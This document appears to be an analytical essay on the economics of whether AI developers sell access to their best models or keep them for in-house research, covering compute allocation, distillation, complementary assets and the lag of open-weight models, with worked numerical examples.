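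*When Does Start-Up Innovation Spur the Gale of Creative Destruction?*, an earlier paper by the same economists (Gans, Hsu and Stern, 2000), examined whether more than 100 start-ups sold their ideas to established firms or competed with them. Start-ups were more likely to sell if they had stronger intellectual property or if specialised complementary assets were expensive to acquire. Drug start-ups tended to sell, while many electronics start-ups competed. By analogy, an AI developer would license a patented molecule but keep a software technique for its own products. The analogy is imperfect because a large developer can afford assets that a start-up cannot.

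Secrecy works especially well for AI R&D because customers see the finished model but not the method that trained it. In *Control Versus Execution*, Ching, Gans and Stern (2018) describe a choice between investing in control of an idea, which delays its commercial use, and investing in execution to advance faster than competitors. A developer that improves its training every few weeks would gain little from waiting for a patent on each change. Departing staff can still take its secrets with them, as Arrow noted of firms in general.

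Selling access to a model largely avoids Arrow's paradox, because a customer can try the model on a few problems and judge its value without acquiring the parameters. But the customer has to reveal information about its own work for the model to be of much help. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, called this the "Reverse Information Paradox" in a July 2026 post that PPC Land summarised. He recommends that companies keep their data in private cloud systems and use software that lets them switch between AI suppliers. Microsoft sells both, as Fortune (2026) pointed out, so Nadella has an interest in the matter. The problem is still real, and it gives customers with valuable secrets a reason to pay less for access or to avoid it.

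### Trading, and why shopping centres let space

Financial trading is the clearest example of a field where ideas lose value when shared. In *How the AI Labs Make Profit (Maybe, Eventually)*, Abramovitch (May 2026) argued that AI companies will start their own businesses, and his main example was trading. He thought they would soon have to make a profit and had few ways to do it. If they cut research, they would lose their place at the frontier. Raising prices would be difficult because customers can switch easily and open competitors catch up within 6 to 12 months. Using their best model internally would avoid both problems. Trading firms together earn roughly $200 billion a year in net trading revenue.

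In a discussion with readers, Abramovitch, a former quantitative trader, gave the example of a 1% difference in the price of bitcoin between two exchanges. On $100 million of trades a year, the gap is worth $1 million to one trader. If a second trader learns of it, their competition might narrow the gap to 0.5%. The opportunity is then worth $500,000 in total, or $250,000 each if they divide it equally. The first trader has lost $750,000 by sharing the idea, and the second would pay at most $250,000 for it, so no fee can make the sale worthwhile.

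One reader asked why shopping centres and airports rent space to coffee shops instead of running the shops themselves. Abramovitch replied that a landlord specialises in property, can take most of the profit through high rents, and would gain little from an ordinary business like selling coffee. He sees trading as different because the margins can be extreme and AI companies already employ many former traders. He thinks an AI company could, in under a year, build a trading business that earns $1 billion or more annually.

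The owner of a shopping centre controls a scarce input, but has reason to enter a tenant's business only if it expects to earn more from running the shop than the shopkeeper would pay in rent. Landlords can also promise a tenant not to let another unit to a direct competitor. An AI developer could similarly give one trading firm exclusive use of a model for trading and charge for the exclusivity. It would lose the other trading firms' fees but keep its customers in every other industry.

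Abramovitch cites only rumours as evidence that trading inside AI companies has already begun. His claim that these companies badly need new income is also less plausible now, because *Unit economics vs. the singularity*, an essay from later in 2026, describes Anthropic as about to have its first profitable quarter. The argument from competing use does not depend on that claim, since a profitable company would also prefer $1 million to $250,000.

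### How long a lead lasts

In July 2026 the journalist Alex Kantrowitz argued that the size of a developer's lead should determine whether it sells access to its models (*When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell*, in his newsletter Big Technology). In his view, if one or two companies have the best models and a long lead, they should sell access at a high markup. If several companies are roughly level, they should sell products built on their models, because competition will hold down the price of access. A company with a narrow lead, which he thought OpenAI and Anthropic had, may do best to stop selling its best model and use it to build products that competitors cannot yet match.

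Kantrowitz was writing mainly about software, and he called the scenario unlikely. Withholding the best models would probably destroy a company's API revenue, which would be awkward before a public offering. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had disavowed the idea the same week, saying, "Concentration of power with AI is a terrifying thing."

How long a developer's lead lasts also depends on what it sells. In distillation, a company trains its own model on the outputs of another company's model and acquires some of the same abilities at a fraction of the cost. Every customer of a frontier model receives the outputs needed for distillation, so selling access can shorten the lead that makes access valuable. *Unit economics vs. the singularity* concludes that if progress slows, distilled and open-weight models will push prices down towards the cost of computing. Customers can often switch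 models by changing one setting.

Competition at the frontier has increased since Kantrowitz wrote. In *Edition 15*, Patience (2026) reports that Meta released a closed model in October 2026 that put it at the frontier with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Three days later, Meta published the weights of another model, which runs on two desktop computers. Patience observes that open-weight models can limit what other developers charge even if few customers use them. But this evidence covers only released models, and a developer whose products are level with its rivals' could still be well ahead in what it hasn't released.

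### Selling, withholding and selling something weaker

An invented example shows how these considerations combine. Suppose a developer's best model could complete 20 large research projects worth 10 each and 980 small ones worth 1 each, or 1,180 in total. Selling access earns the developer 10% of the value of its customers' projects. It has the staff to run only the large projects itself, and would keep 60% of their value if nobody else had the model. It also has a weaker model that can do only the small projects and would earn it 7% of their value.

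The developer earns 118 from general sale (10% of 1,180) and 120 from complete withholding (60% of 200). Withholding earns it only 2 more, while society loses 980 in value because nobody does the small projects. If the developer keeps the best model for the large projects and sells the weaker one for the rest, it earns 120 + 68.6, or about 189. It gives up little in fees to protect the valuable discoveries, because most of its customers' projects are small and bring in nearly as much with the weaker model. A developer in this position would keep its API open and sell its second-best model through it.

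The developer could also sell the best model to everyone and compete with its customers on the large projects. If the developer and four customers were equally likely to finish each large project first, the developer would win a fifth of the value of these projects and keep 60% of that, or 24. Fees of 10% on everything else would bring in 114, for a total of 138.

Now suppose rivals start selling equally good models. The developer has to cut its prices and loses some customers, so its fees fall to 5% of the value of outside projects. Each large project still has five equally placed contenders, even if the developer withholds its own model. Hardly anyone buys the weaker model.

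| What the developer does | No rival has an equal model | Rivals sell equal models |
|---|---|---|
| Sells the best model to everyone | 118 | 59 |
| Keeps it and runs the large projects | 120 | 24 |
| Keeps it, runs the large projects and sells the weaker model | 189 | About 24 |
| Sells it to everyone and also runs the large projects | 138 | 81 |

With many rivals, withholding becomes the worst choice, because it no longer keeps the model out of anyone's hands. Rivals do not necessarily stop the developer from doing research of its own, though. Its best choice in the table is to sell access and compete for discoveries at the same time. (The figures leave out what it spends on projects that somebody else finishes first. If that came to more than 22, it would do better just to sell.)

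A short lead can reverse the result even with a single rival. Suppose the developer keeps its best model, sells the weaker one, and earns 6 from each large project it finishes before the rival catches up, but nothing from the others. It has to finish nine of the twenty to beat the 118 from general sale, since eight would bring the total to 116.6 and nine to 122.6. If it releases the best model as soon as its lead ends and collects the usual 10% on the unfinished large projects, it only has to finish six. A developer with a temporary lead therefore has to decide how many months to wait before selling, and it gains more from waiting if it can complete projects faster.

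Kantrowitz's advice for a company with a long lead holds only if the company can charge high fees. Suppose the lack of rivals lets the developer double its fees, to 20% for the best model and 14% for the weaker one. General sale would earn 236, but keeping the best model and selling the weaker one would earn 257. If the two fees stay in the same proportion, general sale earns more only if the developer can charge more than about 24% of the value of its customers' projects. Per-token fees are unlikely to reach that level when customers must pay before they know what a project is worth, which may be one reason developers are interested in royalties.

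### The cost of releasing a model

The example leaves out the drawbacks of releasing a model. According to Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, a company has to build filters against misuse, design interfaces, make arrangements with cloud partners and consult its lawyers before it can sell a new model. It also has to train the model for general tasks such as making slides, which AI R&D does not require. All of this slows down work on the next model, and serving customers takes up computing power. Patel adds that companies may come to fear a political reaction if each release visibly eliminates jobs.

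He expects the benefits of release to shrink at the same time, because the leading company would earn more in the long run by reaching superintelligence first than by selling a little more of its current models. He therefore predicts that the gap between the best internal and public models will grow. In the example with many rivals, keeping the best model earns 57 less than selling it and competing. Keeping it would still be more profitable if the time saved raised the next model's value by more than 57. Even *Unit economics vs. the singularity*, which otherwise argues that competition will drive prices down, predicts in a footnote that Anthropic will keep its best model internal because it could help create the next one.

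Companies can also hold models back because they consider them dangerous. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios story, draws on more than two dozen sources. According to Parekh's summary of the story in *The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It* (2026), some people in this debate ask whether to keep future models for internal use only, and others ask whether to train them at all.

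Patel replies that a model too dangerous for the public is even more dangerous when it is building its own successor. From outside, a company that withholds a model out of caution looks the same as one that withholds it for profit, but the two would use the model differently internally. A company that accepted Patel's point would restrict its own researchers too, while one protecting a commercial lead would want them to use the model as much as possible.

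## How AI companies divide computing power between their own research and their customers

AI companies must divide their chips between serving customers and running experiments for the next model. The incentive to keep automated research in-house should be strongest for AI R&D, because the companies already have most of what it requires, including the researchers, the training code and the newest models. They mainly need more chips, which their customers also want to use.

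### The value of the last chip

A developer that wants the highest return should move computing power to its own research until the last unit is worth as much there as customers would pay for it. Suppose a developer rents 100 units. The *n*th unit it gives to customers brings in 100 − *n*, because it serves the highest-paying customers first. The *n*th unit it gives to research is worth 90 − *n*, because researchers run the most promising experiments first. The developer should sell 55 units to customers and keep 45 for research, because the last unit is worth 45 in either use. Moving one more unit to research would gain 44 and lose 45.

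Automation makes computing power more valuable for research. If better models make each research unit worth 50% more, the *n*th one is worth 1.5 × (90 − *n*). The developer now keeps 54 units for research and customers get 46, about a sixth fewer than before. At that split, the last unit is worth 54 in either use.

However, customers lose no computing power if the developer can rent more at 45 a unit. It then rents 15 more units, uses 60 for research and still has 55 for customers. Automated research takes computing power away from customers only if the developer can't get more of it at the old price.

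Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that gives a rough size for this effect:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45

Labour here includes the work of both people and AI. If AI doubles it while the number of chips stays the same, progress rises by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46. The value of an extra chip rises by the same factor, because there are more ideas for each chip to test. If chips still cost what they did, the developer should keep adding them until its research computing has doubled too. (Returns fall more slowly in this formula than in the example with 100 units, so the developer adds more.)

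### Customers pay for the next chips

Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025 and took in $4.5 billion in revenue, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), so investors had to cover the difference. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue exceeded its computing costs, including the cost of computing power used for research. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts that quarter's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*, reports from a company filing that computing costs had risen to 58% of revenue.

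A developer that stopped selling its models would therefore have more chips for research this month but much less money to rent chips next year, and it would find it harder to borrow. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes planned data centres that cost tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, well beyond the developers' current profits. It concludes from Anthropic's case that financing probably won't be the first thing to hold back growth. But whoever finances such a project expects to be repaid with money from future customers.

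Better models speed up research, which leads to better models. They also create a second feedback loop by attracting more revenue, which pays for more chips to help train better models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) includes this kind of economic feedback in a model of AI R&D. It does not estimate from data whether the acceleration would sustain itself, leaving that to future work.

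The supply of chips may become a tighter limit than money. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half. These developers can still grow by outbidding other users. Once they have most of the world's supply, they can grow only about as fast as manufacturers add to it. Their situation would then be closer to the example with a fixed 100 units, in which more computing power for research leaves less for customers.

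### Where the computing power goes

Anthropic spent most of its 2025 computing budget on research and training, according to Epoch AI. The share spent on serving customers has probably risen since, because revenue has grown much faster than computing costs, although higher prices or cheaper ways of running models could explain part of the difference in growth.

More recent figures cover only computing used for research, so they don't show how much went to customers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, proposes that companies track three things, one of which is how they allocate computing power. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), citing that post, reports that AI-driven work used about 12% of Anthropic's AI R&D computing in the week of 13–20 July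 and safety work about 6%.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every job that runs on their chips and publish the totals. Their sample disclosure for a company under no restrictions allocates 66% of computing power to capabilities research. In a second sample, for a company that has agreed to slow down, capabilities research gets 20% and customers get 51%. These figures illustrate the format and are not estimates for any real company.

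A developer may also be unable to reassign chips to research when those chips run its models on cloud services sold by Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Epoch AI estimates that these chips made up roughly 10% of Anthropic's computing power in 2025.

OpenAI has published a rare example of computing power moving from one use to another. On 7 August 2026, the company restricted its Astra model to higher-security research environments after preliminary evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI reported in September that, over the week after the restriction, the computing power used for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Reinforcement learning on other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the decline, so most of the freed capacity went to other research. The allocation rule would predict this if the next-best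 experiments were still worth more than customers' fees. But the result would look the same if OpenAI had fixed the research budget in advance and its researchers used all of it.

### What the companies have measured

Outsiders cannot observe the value of the last chip a company assigns to research, so the evidence on automation is indirect. The closest measure is agent use by OpenAI's researchers, because the company values it at API prices, the amount customers would pay for the same tokens. In mid-August 2026, the median member of the research organisation used more than $600 worth a day and the top tenth more than $7,000. OpenAI put the median at $2,400 in its November report, and Udinmwen gives $23,000 a day for the heaviest users.

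At $2,400 a day, a researcher would use about $600,000 of tokens over 250 working days a year. OpenAI loses less than that in fees if some of the chips would otherwise have been idle or if it could have sold the extra tokens only at a discount. The figures also measure spending rather than results, so they rise even when a researcher leaves agents running on a bad idea.

OpenAI also compares how long agents run with how long people work. Before June 2026, agents in the research organisation ran for fewer hours in total than people worked. By mid-August they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. An agent may do much more or much less than a person in eight hours, so this does not mean that agents did three quarters of the research. A smaller sign of change is that attendance fell at the office hours several teams held for colleagues with broken experiments, and one team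 stopped holding them.

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day into its shared codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, points out that this does not mean eight times as much research, since coding is only part of the job. He calculates that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagree with him. Estimates vary widely because they depend on how research output grows with code. For example, eight times the code would mean 2.8 times the research if output grew with the square root of code, but only twice the research if it grew with the cube root.

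Success rates come closer to measuring completed work. According to Udinmwen, OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks on inference software, which runs finished models. These rates cover only the tasks that researchers chose to hand over, and researchers may keep the hardest ones for themselves. In OpenAI's data for the six months before its September report, over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

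Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI R&D work in August. The 12% figure for July is compatible with that estimate because it measures a share of chips, and a large training run that people direct can use far more computing power than hundreds of small tasks that Claude leads. Neither figure measures a share of progress.

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the benchmark analysis, and drops to 1.4 times when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the acceleration.

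Tadepalli replies that if AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong reason to give them more chips for experiments. After accounting for those chips, he attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI itself. The dispute is partly about how to assign credit, because in his account AI is also the reason for adding the chips. But if the gains depend on extra chips, a developer cannot get the full benefit of automated research without increasing its computing power for research.

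### What a rival can do with a released model

A developer that releases a model earns fees but also helps its competitors, who can buy access and distil the model by training their own models on its outputs. OpenAI has accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of doing this with OpenAI's models. OpenAI hides its models' full reasoning partly to make such copying harder.

Competitors can also use a released model for their own AI research. The economist Parker Whitfill imagines OpenAI using GPT-6 to train GPT-7, and GPT-7 to train GPT-8. A close competitor could then use GPT-8 to train GPT-9 without paying to develop GPT-7 or GPT-8. Whitfill suggests that the competitor would take the lead after spending far less, and asks how OpenAI could prevent this, legally or technically.

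The follower would certainly save money, but it might not take the lead. OpenAI can use GPT-8 too, usually before anyone else. If OpenAI had the model to itself for four months, a follower with equally good staff and as many chips would finish GPT-9 about four months after OpenAI did. Whitfill's argument is stronger as a claim about how leads grow. A developer that releases each model speeds up its competitors' research as well as its own, so its lead stays near four months however many generations it trains. If it keeps its models to itself, they speed up only its own research, and its lead can grow. Toner and colleagues warn that faster AI research could widen the gap between the best systems inside companies and those available to the public.

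A developer can protect its lead without closing its API by delaying a release, selling a weaker model, or limiting how much each customer can use. A usage limit would hinder a rival that wants to run thousands of automated researchers without hindering a law firm. Anthropic also guards information about its research, and told METR that it had redacted parts of the assessment to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

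A chip shortage leads the developer to sell somewhat less, while the risk of helping rivals affects whether it should sell at all. A rival distilling a popular model needs only a small part of its output, so most of the harm comes from releasing the model, and serving a sixth fewer customers hardly reduces it. In the first example, the 55 units for customers earn 3,960 in total, while using them for research would add at most 990. The developer should therefore stop selling only if release would cost it more than 2,970 in lost advantage. Once automation makes research units worth 50% more, that threshold falls to about 2,570. It would fall further if the developer also lost the income from exclusive discoveries.

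### What researchers expected in 2025

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers about these choices in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. Twenty gave a clear view on whether companies would release models that can meaningfully speed up AI research. Ten of them expected the models to stay internal, four expected public release, and six gave mixed answers, for example that Meta would behave differently from OpenAI.

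The interviewees gave these reasons:

| Reason | Points towards | Interviews that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping an advantage over competitors | Internal use | 12 |
| Limited computing power | Internal use | 10 |
| Security, and preventing others from copying abilities | Internal use | 6 |
| Need for revenue and investment | Release | 10 |
| Government intervention | Release | 7 |
| Business model and company culture | Release | 6 |
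| Outside customers' specialised uses | Release | 4 |
| Secrets leak anyway | Release | 3 |

The same person could give reasons on both sides, so the counts don't show how many people held each view. One interviewee illustrated the shortage of computing power by suggesting that $100,000 of it might do the work of $1 million in researchers' salaries. A startup founder thought people overestimate the chance of secrecy, because the companies have to raise another $20 billion every year and need growing revenue to do it. Another interviewee expected developers to train a large model, keep it in-house, and distil it into cheaper models for sale, which would protect the original from rivals and use fewer chips per customer.

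The sample is small and far from random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and about one in seven agreed. They found seven participants through published papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, eight through conference workshops, and ten through professional contacts and recommendations from earlier participants. This is a reasonable way to find people who have thought about the question, but it probably overrepresents those who take rapid automation seriously. Only seven worked at a frontier developer at the time, and four more had done so before. Field interpreted the interviews alone, and the team used Claude to sort participants into categories such as "expects internal". The 50% and 20% figures represent ten and four people, so classifying a few participants differently would change them noticeably.

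Releases in 2026 do not support the strongest version of the forecast. The study asked about models that can meaningfully contribute to frontier development, and companies now sell such models. OpenAI reports that experiments per researcher rose along with the use of Codex, a coding agent it also sells to the public, although the company's computing power grew over the same period. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, three months after restricting its own researchers' use of the Astra model. Meta's October releases, one of them with open weights, also went against the forecast.

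The milder forecast, that companies would increasingly reserve such systems for themselves, has held up better. METR's team examined performance data for Anthropic models that the public could not use, and researchers at several companies start working with new models before release. So far, companies seem to be giving themselves early access more than withholding models permanently. But they often don't disclose decisions to withhold models, so anyone who judges by announcements will tend to underestimate how much companies keep to themselves.

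## What outside users have that AI companies lack

An AI company's researchers may get a new model months before anyone else, but research needs more than a model. A hospital group has patients, a chemical company has records of decades of failed experiments, and a drug firm knows how to get a regulator to approve a trial. These assets give outsiders a reason to do their own research and a chance to keep the profits, as long as AI companies can't easily acquire them too.

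### Profits from inventions that others can copy

The British company EMI brought the CAT scanner, which builds cross-sectional pictures of the body from X-rays, to the American market in 1973. An EMI engineer had done the underlying research. EMI lost its lead within six years and had left the business by the eighth. Hydari and Muzaffar (2026) explain in *Going Headless?* that General Electric and Siemens were better placed to profit because they had the factories, hospital sales teams and service networks.

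Teece (1986), in *Profiting From Technological Innovation*, concluded from such cases that when imitation is easy, the profits from an invention may go to the owners of complementary assets instead of the inventor. The assets have to be scarce. A revised version of the paper, *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, calls an asset generic if it needs no tailoring to the invention. For example, someone who invents a new running shoe can hire an ordinary shoe factory. Mazda's rotary engine, by contrast, needed special repair shops, which were useless without the engine. An inventor with strong legal protection has time to build or buy such assets. Without that protection, competitors can copy the invention while the inventor is still looking for the assets.

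Patents protect new chemicals better than most inventions, but competitors with similar models can still design other molecules that act on the same protein. Ben Liu runs Formation Bio, which focuses on developing drugs rather than discovering them. He reports in *Uneven Frontiers* that the number of drugs in development per target has risen from two or three to seven or eight over two decades. If AI raises that number further, each molecule will be worth less, and the assets needed to turn one into a medicine will matter more.

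An AI company can buy some of those assets. Standard laboratory tests vary little between laboratories, and AI companies have begun to set up their own. They can gain some regulatory experience by hiring the right people. Unpublished data can be harder to get, because its owner may refuse to sell. If a drug firm has spent twenty years recording which compounds failed in lung tissue, nobody else can recreate that record without repeating the experiments.

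Trial capacity is scarce because companies have to recruit patients, treat them and wait for results. Liu points out that the number of drug candidates has roughly doubled in a decade while approvals have stayed at around 50 a year. He also notes that buyers often pay tens of millions of dollars upfront for a drug untested in people, but may pay hundreds of millions or billions after strong results in a Phase 2 trial, which tests whether the drug works in patients.

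That price gap is weaker evidence of a bottleneck than it looks, because the companies that run trials could be earning only an ordinary return. In Liu's calculation for a hypothetical drug, the value rises fourfold between the Phase 1 and Phase 2 results. About 30% of Phase 2 trials succeed, so removing the risk of failure would multiply the value by about 3.3 (1/0.3). Adding two years of waiting at his 13% discount rate raises that to about 4.3. The flat number of approvals is better evidence, although it could also mean that many of the extra candidates were poor.

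Somebody also has to take responsibility for the results. *Redrawing the AI Map* (Hydari and Muzaffar, 2026) argues that this matters more when an output is expensive to check and when responsibility for it cannot pass to another organisation. A computer can check a mathematical proof, so it hardly matters who supplied it. A treatment plan for a trial is expensive to check, and the doctors and the company running the trial remain responsible for the patients whichever model wrote it. The paper is theoretical and uses illustrations instead of data. An AI company could run the trial itself and accept the liability, but it would need the staff, records and procedures that drug firms already have.

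None of this gives outsiders much of an advantage in AI R&D, because the AI companies already own most of what it requires.

### Knowledge that is costly to move

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) granted that well-chosen experts might have the best scientific knowledge, but he was more concerned with knowledge of particular circumstances, such as a shipper's knowledge of which vessels will sail half empty. This knowledge is useful because circumstances keep changing. It seldom reaches a central planner because statistics leave out the details that matter.

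A technician knows that a freezer broke down last Tuesday and spoiled a batch of cells. A model may recall the published chemistry better than any chemist and still lack that information. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig reply to Hayek that AI can turn know-how into something a central owner can store, but the owner can store the freezer fault only if somebody logs it. Hayek also showed that prices let people act on local knowledge without explaining it. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and its users economise, though few of them need to know why. Similarly, a laboratory with a promising result can buy more tokens without first persuading the developer that the disease it studies deserves the computing power.

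Eric von Hippel, who studies innovation at MIT, calls information "sticky" if it is expensive to transfer to someone else in a usable form. His book *Democratizing Innovation* (2005) cites a study by Teece of 26 projects that moved fully developed technology between countries. Although both sides cooperated, transferring the information accounted for 19% of project costs on average and as much as 59%.

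Information can be sticky because people cannot put it into words, or because there is too much of it. Von Hippel describes a machine that used a camera to place chips on circuit boards. It worked in its developers' laboratory but failed in the customer's factory whenever a board was light yellow. The factory's staff knew the boards varied in colour but hadn't mentioned it because they didn't know it mattered. The developers had received only green samples and hadn't thought to ask.

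Users therefore tend to invent things that depend on knowing what they need, while manufacturers tend to invent things that depend on technical expertise. In a study of 64 improvements to two types of scientific instrument, users developed 82% of those that let the instrument do something new, but only 13% of those that made it more convenient or reliable. Susumu Ogawa found the same division of labour in 24 inventory systems that the retailer Seven-Eleven Japan developed with the electronics company NEC. His study controlled for expected profit, which suggests that manufacturers don't leave new functions to users only because there is less money in them. BBVA OpenMind's overview of user innovation cites historical studies of other industries, in which user firms developed nearly all the most important innovations in oil refining and the most widely licensed chemical processes.

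A language model makes technical know-how less sticky, because a laboratory can get help with software or molecular design for the price of some tokens. Ogawa found that users did less of the technical design when the technical knowledge was harder to transfer. If models make it easier to transfer, users should do more of the design, and more research should happen outside AI companies. That assumes the knowledge of users' needs stays sticky, but AI agents may make it easier to transfer too. An agent working in the factory could have asked many questions about the circuit boards, including what colour they were.

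### Inventions in many industries

Users' inventions also make the underlying technology more valuable. An electric motor, for example, is not much use until someone designs a lathe, a lift or a washing machine around it. *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, by Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, studies general-purpose technologies such as the steam engine, the electric motor and the semiconductor, which many industries use and which keep improving. Each improvement makes R&D in those industries more productive.

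Suppose an improvement to an AI model costs 100 and is worth 10 to each industry that uses it, and the developer can collect 4 of that 10. The developer needs more than 25 industries to use the improvement before it makes a profit. It would struggle to run research in that many fields itself, so it has a strong reason to sell access widely and let users invent the applications.

However, the improvement would be worth making if more than ten industries used the model. With 15, the total benefit would be 150, but the developer would collect only 60, so it would not make the improvement. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg warned that ordinary market dealings between a technology's suppliers and its users can produce too little innovation, too late. If the developer did the research in some industries itself, it could collect more of the 10 in each. The theory is therefore an argument for a wide range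 of users, but it also gives the developer a reason to do its own research in the most valuable fields.

### Giving away know-how by using a model

The more an outsider's advantage depends on private knowledge, the more the outsider has to lose by sharing that knowledge with a supplier. Nadella (2026) argues in *The Reverse Information Paradox* that customers give a supplier both money and know-how in exchange for using its model.

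Besides the documents that customers reveal, Nadella is concerned about their "exhaust", which includes the prompts people write, the tools their agents use and, above all, the corrections they make. A chemist who tells a model that its proposed reaction fails in humid weather may be writing down something that no paper contains. One correction is worth little, but a developer that could learn from thousands of them, across many laboratories, might produce a model that needs fewer. Laboratories that had never employed those chemists could then pay to use their know-how through the model, or the developer could use it in its own drug programme.

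The effect depends on how fast the customer learns new things. Suppose the customer is a laboratory that knows 1,000 useful facts its supplier does not, and each month it reveals 3% of those the supplier still lacks. If it learns nothing new, it will have about 480 left after two years. If it also discovers 20 new ones a month, the number will fall more slowly and settle near 667, where discoveries offset disclosures. Halving the disclosure rate to 1.5% would double that level to about 1,333. A laboratory can therefore share a good deal and stay ahead only if it keeps running original experiments.

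Nadella doesn't measure how much know-how leaks, and the usual contracts already limit it. According to Hydari and Muzaffar, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all offer business terms that by default exclude customers' inputs and outputs from training. These terms do not cover an employee who pastes results into a personal account. A supplier whose own agent runs the work can also see which tools customers use, where their projects fail and which answers they accept. It can use that information to improve its product without training on customers' data, and an outsider would find it hard to tell whether the supplier was only observing its customers or also learning from them.

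Nadella wants companies to build private evaluations, which are tests of what counts as a good result in their own work. A drug firm could test how well each new model predicts the unpublished results of 200 old experiments. It would then know whether a cheaper or safer supplier was good enough, which would make a threat to leave its current supplier believable. Running the evaluation on a supplier's computers would still reveal the questions, though not the answers. Nadella also recommends that companies keep their own records of agents' work and train models inside systems they control. In an earlier essay, *A frontier without an ecosystem is not stable*, he proposed testing whether a company could replace the general model without losing the expertise it had built around it.

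He objects that suppliers learn from their customers but forbid customers to train models on the outputs they pay for. Changing that rule would help a laboratory keep what it learns. But it would also make distillation easier for the supplier's competitors, who can also be customers, so suppliers are unlikely to change the rule willingly.

Microsoft has a commercial interest in this advice, which is a reason to discount Nadella's sense of urgency, but the mechanism he describes does not depend on who sells the solution.

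The surest protection is for customers to run a model on their own machines, since their questions and corrections can stay there. This can require a lot of hardware. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes of memory even at half a byte each. A large drug company can afford that hardware, but a university group would probably have to rent a private system from a cloud company and trust that company's promises.

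### How far thinking can replace experiments

Laboratories and the capacity to run trials give outside users an advantage only as long as research depends on them. Research may depend on them less if, as Cunningham suggests, more thinking can replace experiments on problems with a simple hidden structure.

Suppose the effect of a drug depends on 20 features of the molecule, each present or absent, which allows 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 different molecules. If every combination behaves in its own way, someone has to test them all. If each feature adds or subtracts a fixed amount, and measurements are exact, 21 tests are enough: one molecule with none of the features, and one with each feature alone. Recognising this structure saves more than a million tests, but someone still has to run those 21.

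Most of the discoveries Cunningham lists come from problems where a computer can quickly score an attempt, such as scheduling jobs in a data centre or speeding up code for AI chips. They show how far a model can get when testing an idea takes almost no effort, but are much weaker evidence of what it can do about a disease for which nobody has collected the right data. Cunningham writes that once a model has gathered all the documented facts relevant to a factual question, it can go further only if someone collects more.

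Liu expects AI to improve drug research soonest where experiments produce results fastest. Designing a molecule comes first, because tests take minutes to days. Predicting whether it is toxic comes next, because tests may take weeks. Predicting whether it will help patients comes last, because a Phase 2 trial can take two to four years and the detailed patient records a model would need largely do not exist.

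Better predictions could still save many trials. If 30% of Phase 2 trials succeed, a company needs an average of 3.3 trials per success. If a model chose candidates so well that 60% succeeded, the company would need only 1.7, and its existing trial capacity would produce twice as many successes. The company would need time to prove that its model was that good. Liu calculates that it would need at least six successes in ten trials to rule out luck by the usual statistical standard. He expects regulators to keep asking for trials until they have seen such evidence in one disease area after another.

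The need for experiments therefore protects outsiders much better in medicine than in mathematics or software, where an AI company can often check results on its own computers. Even in medicine, it may mainly benefit large drug companies that can run many trials. A small laboratory with one clever idea also has to find someone who can run trials, and that could be an AI company.

### Open-weight models and easy switching

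Private data and laboratories are less useful to an outsider who cannot get a good model. Open-weight models give outsiders a fallback that no supplier can withdraw, but this also means that nobody can take the models away from people who misuse them. They also strengthen outsiders who never run one, by giving them an alternative to a developer's model. In the earlier ownership example, the drug firm stopped preparing its data once its alternatives to the developer's model became too poor.

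Open-weight models are only months behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open-weight models took to reach scores that closed models had already achieved. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

Other measurements give longer lags, depending on the model and the skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists an average lag in general ability of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. For cybersecurity, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported a longer lag for the best open model in October 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested another leading Chinese model in April 2026 and found it about eight months behind overall, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by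 eight months*. A laboratory would have to test models on its own kind of work to know which figure applies.

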